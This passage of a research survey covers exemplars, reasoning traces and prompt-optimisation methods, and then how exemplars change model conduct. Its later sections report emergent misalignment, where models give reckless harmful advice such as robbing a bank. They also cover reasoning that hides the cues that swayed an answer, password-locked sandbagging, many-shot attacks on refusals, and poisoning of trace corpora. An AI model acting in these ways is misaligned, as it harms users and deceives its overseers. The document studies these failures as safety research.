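Reasoning models did not clearly overcome the problem. On three of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, compared with 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly and 28.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reasoning models as a group wrote about 40 times as many tokens.

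### The conflicting results side by side

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding exemplars to the prompt. Cells with three figures give results for GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, in that order.

| Source and models | Exemplars | Number | Benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*: Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | Whole R1 traces | Up to 4 | GSM8K, MATH | Little or no gain |
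| *TEMPER*: twelve open models | Simple solutions | 8 | GSM8K | −6.0 |
| Wang and colleagues: five reasoning models | Whole R1 traces, retrieved | 1 to 3 | AIME, GPQA | Losses in all five |
| Wang and colleagues: three reasoning models | Techniques extracted from a retrieved trace | 1 | AIME | +4.0 to +6.0 |
| Singh and colleagues: five small reasoning models | Solved problems, retrieved | 3 | AIME | +0.3 on average |
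| *RAG over Thinking Traces*: three large models | Whole Gemini traces, retrieved | 3 | AIME | 0.0, −5.0, +20.0 |
| The same | The same | 3 | GPQA | −3.0, −1.5, −1.0 |
| The same | 512-token pieces of these traces | 3 | AIME | +5.0, +6.7, +26.7 |
| The same | The same pieces | 3 | GPQA | +1.0, +1.0, +2.0 |
| The same | Traces rewritten as structured steps | 3 | AIME | +5.0, +3.4, +20.0 |

The many-shot results of Chung and colleagues do not fit into the table, because they include no score without exemplars.

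The results conflict less when whole traces are considered separately from shorter material. On GPQA, whole retrieved traces lowered the scores of all eight models that the two retrieval papers tested, from small Qwen3 models to GPT-5. On AIME, whole traces helped only Gemini-2.5-Flash. Most of the gains came from pieces of traces, rewritten traces or extracted techniques.

### Which explanations have support

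The most direct evidence is about the form of the traces. *RAG over Thinking Traces* compared pieces of traces with whole traces, using the same models and the same collection of traces. Pieces did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and equally well in the ninth. But pieces are also much shorter, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from a focused excerpt and how much from a shorter prompt.

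In the same paper, results also depended on which model wrote the traces. Given pieces of traces for the same problems, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 8.3 points lower on AIME when GPT-OSS-120B had written them, 15.0 points higher when QwQ-32B had, and 26.7 points higher when Gemini-2-thinking had. The experiment does not show which property of the traces caused these differences. R1's traces might suit other models less well, but nobody has tested this on the same problems.

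Several exemplars might also confuse a model if their methods are incompatible. The researchers used Gemini-2.5-Flash to check 180 sets of three rewritten traces for contradictions, and it found none. Whole traces might conflict more often because they include abandoned attempts.

Two results partly support the idea that exemplars can hurt accuracy because models copy from them. Removing the exemplar before the answer recovered some accuracy, and Chung and colleagues found that similar exemplars did worse than dissimilar ones on reasoning tasks. Neither result measures how often a model copies. The related idea that a trace disrupts the model's own way of reasoning is still a conjecture.

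Model strength explains part of the pattern, since older and weaker models gained on GSM8K where newer ones did not. It does not explain the results on AIME. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained the most even though it started at 53.3%, while some models that started lower, at 36% and 42%, lost accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Token limits could have pushed the two sets of results in opposite directions, but this too is untested. Exemplars may have raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by helping it finish within its output limit. In the experiments with R1 traces, long exemplars may have lowered the score by leaving too little room for reasoning. Testing whole traces, pieces of traces and rewritten traces on the same models, with a limit high enough for every answer to finish, would show how much of the conflict remains.

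## Turning the model's own attempts into written strategies

When a prompt contains an exemplar, the model has to work out which parts of it apply to the next problem. A model can instead study its own scored attempts at practice problems and write down the general lesson as a written strategy, a short instruction that later prompts contain in place of the full trace. Rewritten traces in a retrieval corpus are similar, but a model produces them by condensing another model's solutions once and never revises them. In the methods below, the text changes as new scores come in while the parameters stay fixed, so their developers often present them as rivals to reinforcement learning.

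### Training-Free GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the form of reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which training favours the attempts that score above their group's average. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the groups and the scores but update a list of lessons instead of the parameters:

1. The model attempts each practice problem five times, with the current list in its prompt. The list starts empty.
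2. A program marks each attempt. As in GRPO, groups that are all right or all wrong teach nothing.
3. The model summarises each attempt, noting which lessons it used and where it went wrong.
4. The model compares the five summaries, with the correct answer at hand. It explains why some attempts succeeded and proposes lessons to add, delete or modify.
5. After all the problems, the model reconciles the proposals, merges overlapping lessons and updates the list. A lesson may have at most 32 words and should describe a way of thinking, not a calculation.

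Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on 100 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model that could write and run code. The 1,500 attempts and the analysis took six hours, cost about $18 and produced 48 lessons. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
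| As many lessons, written without any practice | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| From one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| From five attempts, without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| From five attempts, with the correct answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The second row is a control in which the same model wrote the same number of lessons without practising. Those lessons did not help, so the gain does not come from a longer prompt or general advice. Comparing several attempts and knowing the answers both seem necessary, because removing either one leaves at most 1.4 of the 5.4 points gained on AIME 2025. The version without answers gained only about one point, though Cai and colleagues describe it as robust.

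A gain of 5.4 points is between one and two problems on a 30-problem exam. Random variation between attempts gives each difference a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so this gain is distinguishable from noise, but several others are not. Without the code tool, the lessons added 4.0 and 1.1 points, and with a newer DeepSeek model, they added 2.1 and 1.4.

On web search questions, the lessons raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 63.2% to 67.8%, while the smaller QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method needs a capable model, but QwQ-32B's drop amounts to only one question on a 51-question test.

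### The same comparison at 32 billion parameters

The paper's headline comparison mainly shows that DeepSeek is a stronger model than the ones it is compared with. The frozen DeepSeek model, given lessons, beats models trained by reinforcement learning at a cost of $10,000 or more, but it has 671 billion parameters and they have 32 billion. The best of the trained models scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 59.8% on AIME 2025, and DeepSeek had already beaten both scores before it received any lessons.

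The paper also reports results for smaller models, which allow a fairer comparison. All of them could run code. ReTool trains a model with reinforcement learning to use code while it reasons, and AFM combines reinforcement learning with distillation from teams of agents.

| Model and method | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after | Approximate learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
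| Qwen3-32B, lessons | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, lessons | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 | $3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReTool | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 | $10,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AFM | 29.6 → 66.7 | 23.1 → 59.8 | $10,000 |

On AIME 2024, the lessons added 4.4 points to Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode switched off, while ReTool's training added 37.4 points to a model from an earlier generation. Measuring the exact gap would require testing both methods on the same model, but the starting scores are so close that the choice of base model is unlikely to explain a difference of 33 points.

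The lessons are far cheaper than reinforcement learning, and they can be used with a large model that few people could afford to train. Those are good reasons to use them, but they are not a substitute for reinforcement learning on a model of a given size.

### ReasoningBank

Training-Free GRPO builds its list from practice beforehand and puts the whole list into every prompt. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a memory for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as clicks on a website. The memory grows while the agent works, and the agent receives only the items that seem relevant.

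Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description, and content that sets out the reasoning or the practical insight. An item might, for instance, have the title "Look for further pages" and explain that an order history can continue beyond the first screen. For each new task:

1. Software embeds the task, finds the most similar past tasks, and adds their memory items to the agent's instructions.
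2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without an answer key.
4. From a success, the model extracts strategies that worked. From a failure, it extracts the mistake and a way to avoid it.
5. Software adds the new items to the memory. It doesn't delete or merge old ones.

The table gives success rates in per cent on about 680 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

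| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Records of past attempts | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines from successful attempts | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank, comparing five attempts per task | 51.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

ReasoningBank raised success by 4.6 to 8.3 points and reduced the steps per task by about one. Records of past attempts, which are closest to ordinary exemplars, added only 0.9 to 1.6 points. This suggests that written strategies work better than full records, but the table does not isolate the effect of rewriting because the memories also differ in other ways. For example, ReasoningBank also learns from failures. The method in the last row resembles Training-Free GRPO in comparing several attempts at one task, and it uses several times as much computation.

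### GEPA

A list of lessons grows one entry at a time. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, have a model revise an entire instruction instead. GEPA, which appeared above as a competitor of FLARE, can optimise systems that call a model several times, each time with a different prompt:

1. Start a pool of candidates with the original prompts, and score them on a set of selection problems.
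2. Choose a candidate from the pool and run it on three training problems, saving its reasoning and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show this material to a model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same three problems. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on all the selection problems.
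5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average.

A search that always revises the best candidate overall tends to get stuck, so GEPA also keeps candidates that are best on at least one problem. Suppose there are four selection problems, and candidate A solves the first three, B solves only the fourth, and C solves the first two. GEPA drops C because A solves both of those problems and one more. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of problems on which each is best. B has a low average, but its prompt may contain an insight that A's lacks. On four tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always revised the best candidate.

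Agrawal and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO, so this comparison holds the model fixed, unlike the headline comparison for Training-Free GRPO. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. The table gives test scores.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: answering without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
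| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO gained 3.7. GEPA's largest leads were on HotPotQA and HoVer, where the written feedback listed the documents that the search had missed. GRPO received only a score, so the experiment compares two kinds of feedback as well as two kinds of learning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) raises this problem about such studies in general.

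GRPO may also have been a weak baseline here. It gained one point on HotPotQA and lost one on IFBench, and in most runs it trained only a low-rank adapter. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained all the parameters on a simpler version of HoVer, GEPA led by a similar margin. On the two mathematics tasks, GRPO gained an average of 6.6 points and GEPA gained 4.0, although GRPO's six-point lead on AIME amounts to only about two problems.

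GEPA also beat MIPROv2, which searches for exemplars as well as instructions, by 6.5 points on average with GPT-4.1 mini. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, and later Wan and colleagues, had found exemplars more useful than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to newer models, which follow instructions better. GEPA's written feedback, which MIPROv2 does not use, could be another reason.

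### Agentic Context Engineering

A model that rewrites all its notes at once can lose most of them. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a 2025 method by Suzgun and colleagues, a model keeps a memory of strategies and code snippets and rewrites all of it after each problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran the method on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps for email, music and payments. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory.

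Their own method, ACE, updates its memory piece by piece and never rewrites the whole text. The memory is a list of entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the model. In one call, the model attempts the task and marks the entries that mattered. In a second, it extracts lessons from the attempt, and in a third, it writes only the new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the list and uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates. On AppWorld's standard test, ACE raised an average of two success measures from 53.3% to 70.3%. With full rewriting, the average reached only 56.9%, so about four-fifths of the gain depended on the piecemeal updates.

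The next table gives average scores in per cent with DeepSeek-V3.1. The AppWorld column also includes a harder test. The finance tasks are to label amounts in company filings and to calculate with financial formulas.

| What the model's prompt contains | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt only | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| As many training exemplars as fit | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA's instruction | 46.4 | 72.5 |
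| ACE's list, written without the correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| ACE's list, written with them | 59.4 | 81.9 |

Filling the prompt with exemplars helped much less than ACE's list, but the exemplars had not been selected or optimised. On AppWorld, ACE worked almost as well without answers because the agent could see whether its code ran. The labelling task has no such feedback, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its list during the test without answers. But bad lessons have to be frequent to lower accuracy that much. When the researchers deliberately added harmful lessons at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%. It fell below the original score only when they added them at every step.

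Zhang and colleagues present ACE as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning, but their tables do not include a fine-tuned model. For reinforcement learning, they cite GEPA's comparison.

### ContraPrompt

GEPA's reflecting model reads each attempt separately, whereas *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) compares a failed trace with a successful one on the same problem. The model gets up to three attempts at each problem, and each retry includes feedback on the previous error. Depending on the benchmark, the model solved between 20% and 37% of the problems it first failed when it retried them. A stronger model then reads both traces, looks for a step that only the successful one contains, and writes a rule of the form "When [kind of problem], [strategy] because [reason]". The rules form a decision tree, so the prompt for each new problem includes only the rules for its type.

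With Claude Haiku 4.5, ContraPrompt scored higher than GEPA on all four main benchmarks. It led by 8.3 points on HotPotQA, 7.1 points on GPQA-Diamond (seven questions out of 98), and 0.7 points on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks (four questions out of 540). When the rule-writing model was given only the final answers, average performance fell by 16% in relative terms, the same drop as without any pairs, so the useful information was in the traces.

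The successful attempt usually followed a hint that the first answer was wrong, so the two traces differ in more than their reasoning. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing retries without feedback. Some of the rules also concern format, such as giving only the exact answer on HotPotQA, where the scoring penalises extra words. On BBH, a plain prompt scored 26.1% and GEPA 87.6%, a gain so large that most of it probably comes from answer format.

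The ContraPrompt paper does not include a comparison with ACE. On the financial labelling task with DeepSeek-V3.1, ContraPrompt gained 7.8 points over its baseline and ACE gained 7.6 over a slightly higher baseline, so comparing pairs of traces has no clear advantage on this task.

### Later comparisons

Most later comparisons involve GEPA and come from developers of competing methods, who may favour tasks and budgets that suit their own methods. These developers agree on some of GEPA's limits.

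GEPA needs a fair number of attempts. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), it returned the starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with a budget of 250 calls. With 1,000 calls, this happened in 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

GEPA also helps less with reasoning than with following instructions. *p1* (2026) gave GEPA 15 training and 15 validation problems from reasoning benchmarks, and the resulting prompts scored 0.2 to 1.5 points below the original prompt. On IFBench, with 32 training and 32 validation problems, GEPA gained about 4 and 6 points in two comparisons. *p1* attributes the lower reasoning scores to GEPA memorising details of its training problems.

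GEPA does not consistently outperform MIPROv2 either. Across the nine tasks in *PrefPO* (2026), MIPROv2 had the best score on three and GEPA on two. The paper's own method had the best score on the other four, but its average was only slightly higher than GEPA's (0.875 versus 0.870).

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method competing with ACE, in which an agent revises both the notes and the procedure for writing them. According to the paper, this method needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE, and its notes lost less of their value when a weaker model used them.

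These results suggest that written strategies help most when the model lacks information that fits into a sentence, such as how an app behaves, what a label means or which documents to look for next. They help less when the reasoning itself is hard, as in competition mathematics, where reinforcement learning has produced much larger gains. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines the two methods by running GEPA after every six steps of reinforcement learning.

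### One trace written both ways

Cai and colleagues include a solution that shows what a short rule leaves out. In the problem, ABCD and EFGH are rectangles, the points D, E, C and F lie on a line in that order, and A, D, H and G lie on a circle. Given AB = 107, BC = 16, EF = 184 and FG = 17, the task is to find CE.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Trace, shortened | Put D at (0, 0), A at (0, 16) and C at (107, 0). Let CE = x, so E is at (107 − x, 0) and F at (291 − x, 0). Draw the second rectangle below the line, so H and G are at height −17. The circle then requires x² − 398x + 30,576 = 0, which gives x = 104 or x = 294. E lies between D and C, so x is less than 107, and CE = 104. |
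| Rule, paraphrased from one of the 48 lessons | In geometry, check that each solution lies within the segment or region in question, not on an extension of it. |

The rule covers only the last step of the trace. It gives no help with choosing coordinates or using the circle, so it is useful only to a model that can already do the rest. But it is much shorter than the trace, applies to many other problems, and contains no numbers or special conditions for a model to copy by mistake, as models did with some retrieved traces. Rules can also work for a model that did not write them. GEPA prompts optimised with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from optimising on GPT-4.1 mini directly.

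Cai and colleagues credit the lessons with the correct answer in this example. Without the lessons, the model drew the second rectangle above the line and got about 106.9, which the researchers attribute to a failure to check all the conditions. But 106.9 satisfies every condition stated in the problem and is wrong only because AIME answers are whole numbers. The correct answer depends on drawing the rectangle below the line, and none of the four lessons printed with the solution mentions this. The full trace does show it, but a model that copied that step would go wrong on a problem where both rectangles lie on the same side.

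## Checking what exemplars do to conduct and honesty

Exemplars chosen to raise accuracy may also change how the model addresses users, what it refuses and how honestly it answers. A test on mathematics problems will not detect these changes. They are easiest to see in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Given a question, a base model may repeat it, add more questions, or answer in a form few users would want.

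### Making a base model act like an assistant

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues turned base models into passable assistants with URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. It contains general rules about being helpful, honest and harmless, then three questions with carefully styled answers. The answers begin by taking up the question in a friendly way, often continue as a numbered list, and end with a short summary. One question asks how best to torture a friend who stole money. Its answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better.

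The researchers expected a short prompt to work because fine-tuning had changed so few of the model's word choices. They took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The differences were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". But a single "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal, so changing a small share of tokens can still change conduct a lot.

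The table gives scores from 1 to 5, assigned by OpenAI models. The safety scores come from 200 requests meant to provoke harmful answers.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no exemplars | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain exemplars | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL with three exemplars | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL with eight exemplars | 4.08 | 4.97 |
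| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, no exemplars | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL with one exemplar | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL with three exemplars | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The exemplars do not account for all of the safety gain, because URIAL also contains rules and the plain prompt did not. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.88 on safety with a single exemplar about renewable energy, so most of its gain must have come from the rules or the general style rather than from seeing a refusal. Adding five more exemplars, one of them about safety, raised the smaller model's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 and slightly lowered its helpfulness.

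### Where a few exemplars fall short

Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared base models using URIAL with the developers' fine-tuned versions. The comparison used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
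|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The follow-up scores are low partly because URIAL's exemplars are all single exchanges. When the researchers extended them to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's. Some of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. With those settings, the base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers without exemplars and 7.00 with URIAL.

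Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples. For first answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 3 to 30 examples worked better in the prompt than in training, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. For follow-up answers, fine-tuning was consistently better. Adding more single-exchange exemplars to the prompt taught the model an unintended habit, which pushed its follow-up score below that of the base model with no prompt.

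The tone seems to come from the answers. On Mistral 7B, URIAL's three answers without their questions worked almost as well as the full exemplars (6.94 against 6.99). But pairing each question with another question's answer cut the score to 5.04, so the finding that using random labels makes little difference in classification does not hold for open-ended conversation.

### Harmful exemplars and unrelated questions

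Exemplars may teach a model bad conduct as well as good. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow kind of harmful behaviour then behaves harmfully on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that exemplars alone could cause it, and attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context.

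Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined what in the prompt causes the effect. They collected sets of eight reckless answers to questions about personal finance or extreme sports. They presented these answers either as exemplars, each after its question, or as excerpts from documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 other questions. Claude Opus 4.8 graded Gemini's answers, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

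Over ten sets of finance answers, Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time with exemplars and 0.6% with documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Human graders who did not know which condition each answer came from found similar rates in a sample. The rates with exemplars fell only slightly, to 28.6% and 31.4%, on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

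A further experiment presented one set of finance answers in several ways.

| How the prompt presents the eight answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| As exemplars | 37.5 |
| As documents | 0.0 |
| As questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| As a log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| As the same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3 |
| As documents, with the same request | 68.0 |

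When the example answers were safe, asking Gemini to continue them produced no misaligned answers. Its misaligned answers therefore required both harmful content and a prompt that presented that content as behaviour to continue. The Bayesian account would predict this, because an assistant's own reckless answers, unlike quoted documents, are evidence about what kind of assistant is writing.

More exemplars did not make the effect stronger. The rate was about 40% with two, four or eight finance exemplars, then fell to 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64, as Gemini refused more often. This test used only one collection of exemplars, so the particular answers or the length of the prompt could also explain the fall.

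Other models were much less susceptible. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time with the finance exemplars and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but their test was smaller, with 32 answers per condition. If the answers are independent, zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 exemplars.

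Related research has found that long prompts full of harmful dialogues can overcome a model's refusals. Tampering with a trace corpus could likewise change the conduct of every model that retrieves from it, so developers should control who can add traces.

### The same effect from fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to about 6,000 questions from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field they tried, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

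The effect also appeared in a reasoning model, o3-mini, after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Before this training, the model's reasoning traces often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterward, they sometimes named another character instead, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Someone reading the traces would have had some warning, but only in those cases.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed harmful advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned. These rates are not directly comparable with Gemini's, because the models, questions and graders all differ. But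 Gemini's prompt contained only eight harmful answers, compared with thousands in GPT-4o's training data.

The two effects may also spread differently. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data, using the original model's internal vectors. Fine-tuned models behaved worse on closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models prompted to play an evil character showed no such trend. The paper did not test harmful exemplars, but Gemini's nearly constant rate on unrelated questions looks more like the evil-character result.

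Presentation also matters in training. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

An accidental pattern in the exemplars can also sway a model towards wrong answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice exemplars in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Someone who checked only that reasoning would not have known that the exemplars had influenced the answer.

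In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) repeated the test with newer models, including reasoning models. They measured the pattern's influence by the accuracy gap, which is accuracy when the pattern points to the right answer minus accuracy when it points to a wrong one. If a model scores 80% with the correct option first and 65% with it second, the gap is 15 points. Reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others and, like them, rarely mentioned that the correct answer had always come first in the exemplars.

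Reasoning models acknowledge a cue's influence more often when the cue is easier to justify. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square next to the correct option in every exemplar, then next to a possibly wrong option in the new question. In other prompts, they wrote that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The table shows the percentage of answers changed by the cue for which the model acknowledged its influence.

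| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black squares | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |

All three reasoning models included the squares' influence in their explanations more often than the non-reasoning models did, but they still omitted it most of the time. The true inclusion rates may be slightly higher than measured, because models change 1–5% of their answers even without a cue, and a trace is accurate if it doesn't attribute those changes to the cue.

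More recently, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models with hints in the questions rather than in exemplars. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of them.

An influence can be spread across a reasoning trace, with no single false step that a careful reader could catch. *Thought Branches* (2025) took traces that a model had written with a hint and copied growing portions of them into a prompt without the hint. The model's preference for the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the trace was included. Models given the hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that they reconsidered less.

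A trace that omits a cue can still contain reasoning that the answer depends on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests such traces by making a model unlearn individual steps and checking whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that the answer depended on. Traces are therefore useful evidence of how a model reached an answer, but they cannot rule out that the exemplars influenced it. Changing the exemplars and measuring the accuracy gap is a better test of that influence.

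### Using exemplars to find hidden abilities

Evaluators often want to know what a model can do, including things it normally refuses or fails to do. Exemplars let them test this with little effort, but a low score with exemplars does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

Researchers study this problem with models trained to hide an ability. The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the field. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) treats five-exemplar prompts and fine-tuning as standard methods for restoring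 hidden abilities, and describes fine-tuning as a strong one.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compares the two methods on models whose developers had a real reason to suppress information. Qwen3 and other Chinese models often refuse to answer questions on topics like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 questions on such topics and checked the models' answers against more than 1,500 facts.

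The exemplars were 16 correct answers that the same model had given to unrelated factual questions. The fine-tuning data were examples of honesty on other topics. Neither method supplied the censored facts, so any that appeared must already have been in the model. Both methods made the models more truthful. Fine-tuning had a clear advantage on the smaller of the two main models, which has 8 billion parameters. Over ten answers per question, that model produced 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after.

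Using answers to random chat questions as exemplars also made the models noticeably more truthful, so the exemplars did not work mainly by demonstrating honesty. Perhaps they helped because training had made the models censor the first answer in a conversation more than later ones. The benefit peaked at 16 exemplars. Exemplars also worked on three much larger models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers considered too large to fine-tune. No method removed all the false answers.

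A model that succeeds with exemplars in the prompt has the ability being tested, provided the exemplars do not give the answer away. If it fails, an evaluator with access to the parameters should also try fine-tuning, preferably on a small or unrelated set of examples so that training does not teach that ability. Evaluators should also report scores without exemplars, because exemplars can weaken refusals and make the scores a poor guide to what ordinary users will see.

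### Inspection and reversal

A developer can easily read and delete exemplars. Deleting them completely removes their effect in new conversations, but in an existing conversation, the answers they influenced remain in the context. If the exemplars are retrieved, the developer also has to record which ones the model received each time.

Reading the exemplars is not enough to predict how they will affect a model. The same eight finance answers changed Gemini's behavior a great deal when presented as exemplars but hardly at all when presented as documents, and they had no effect on several other models in either form. A reader of random chat answers would have no reason to expect them to make a model more truthful about Tiananmen Square.

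Fine-tuning is harder to inspect than exemplars in a prompt. A developer can read the training examples but not the resulting parameters, and asking the model about itself is unreliable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tuned models produced harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

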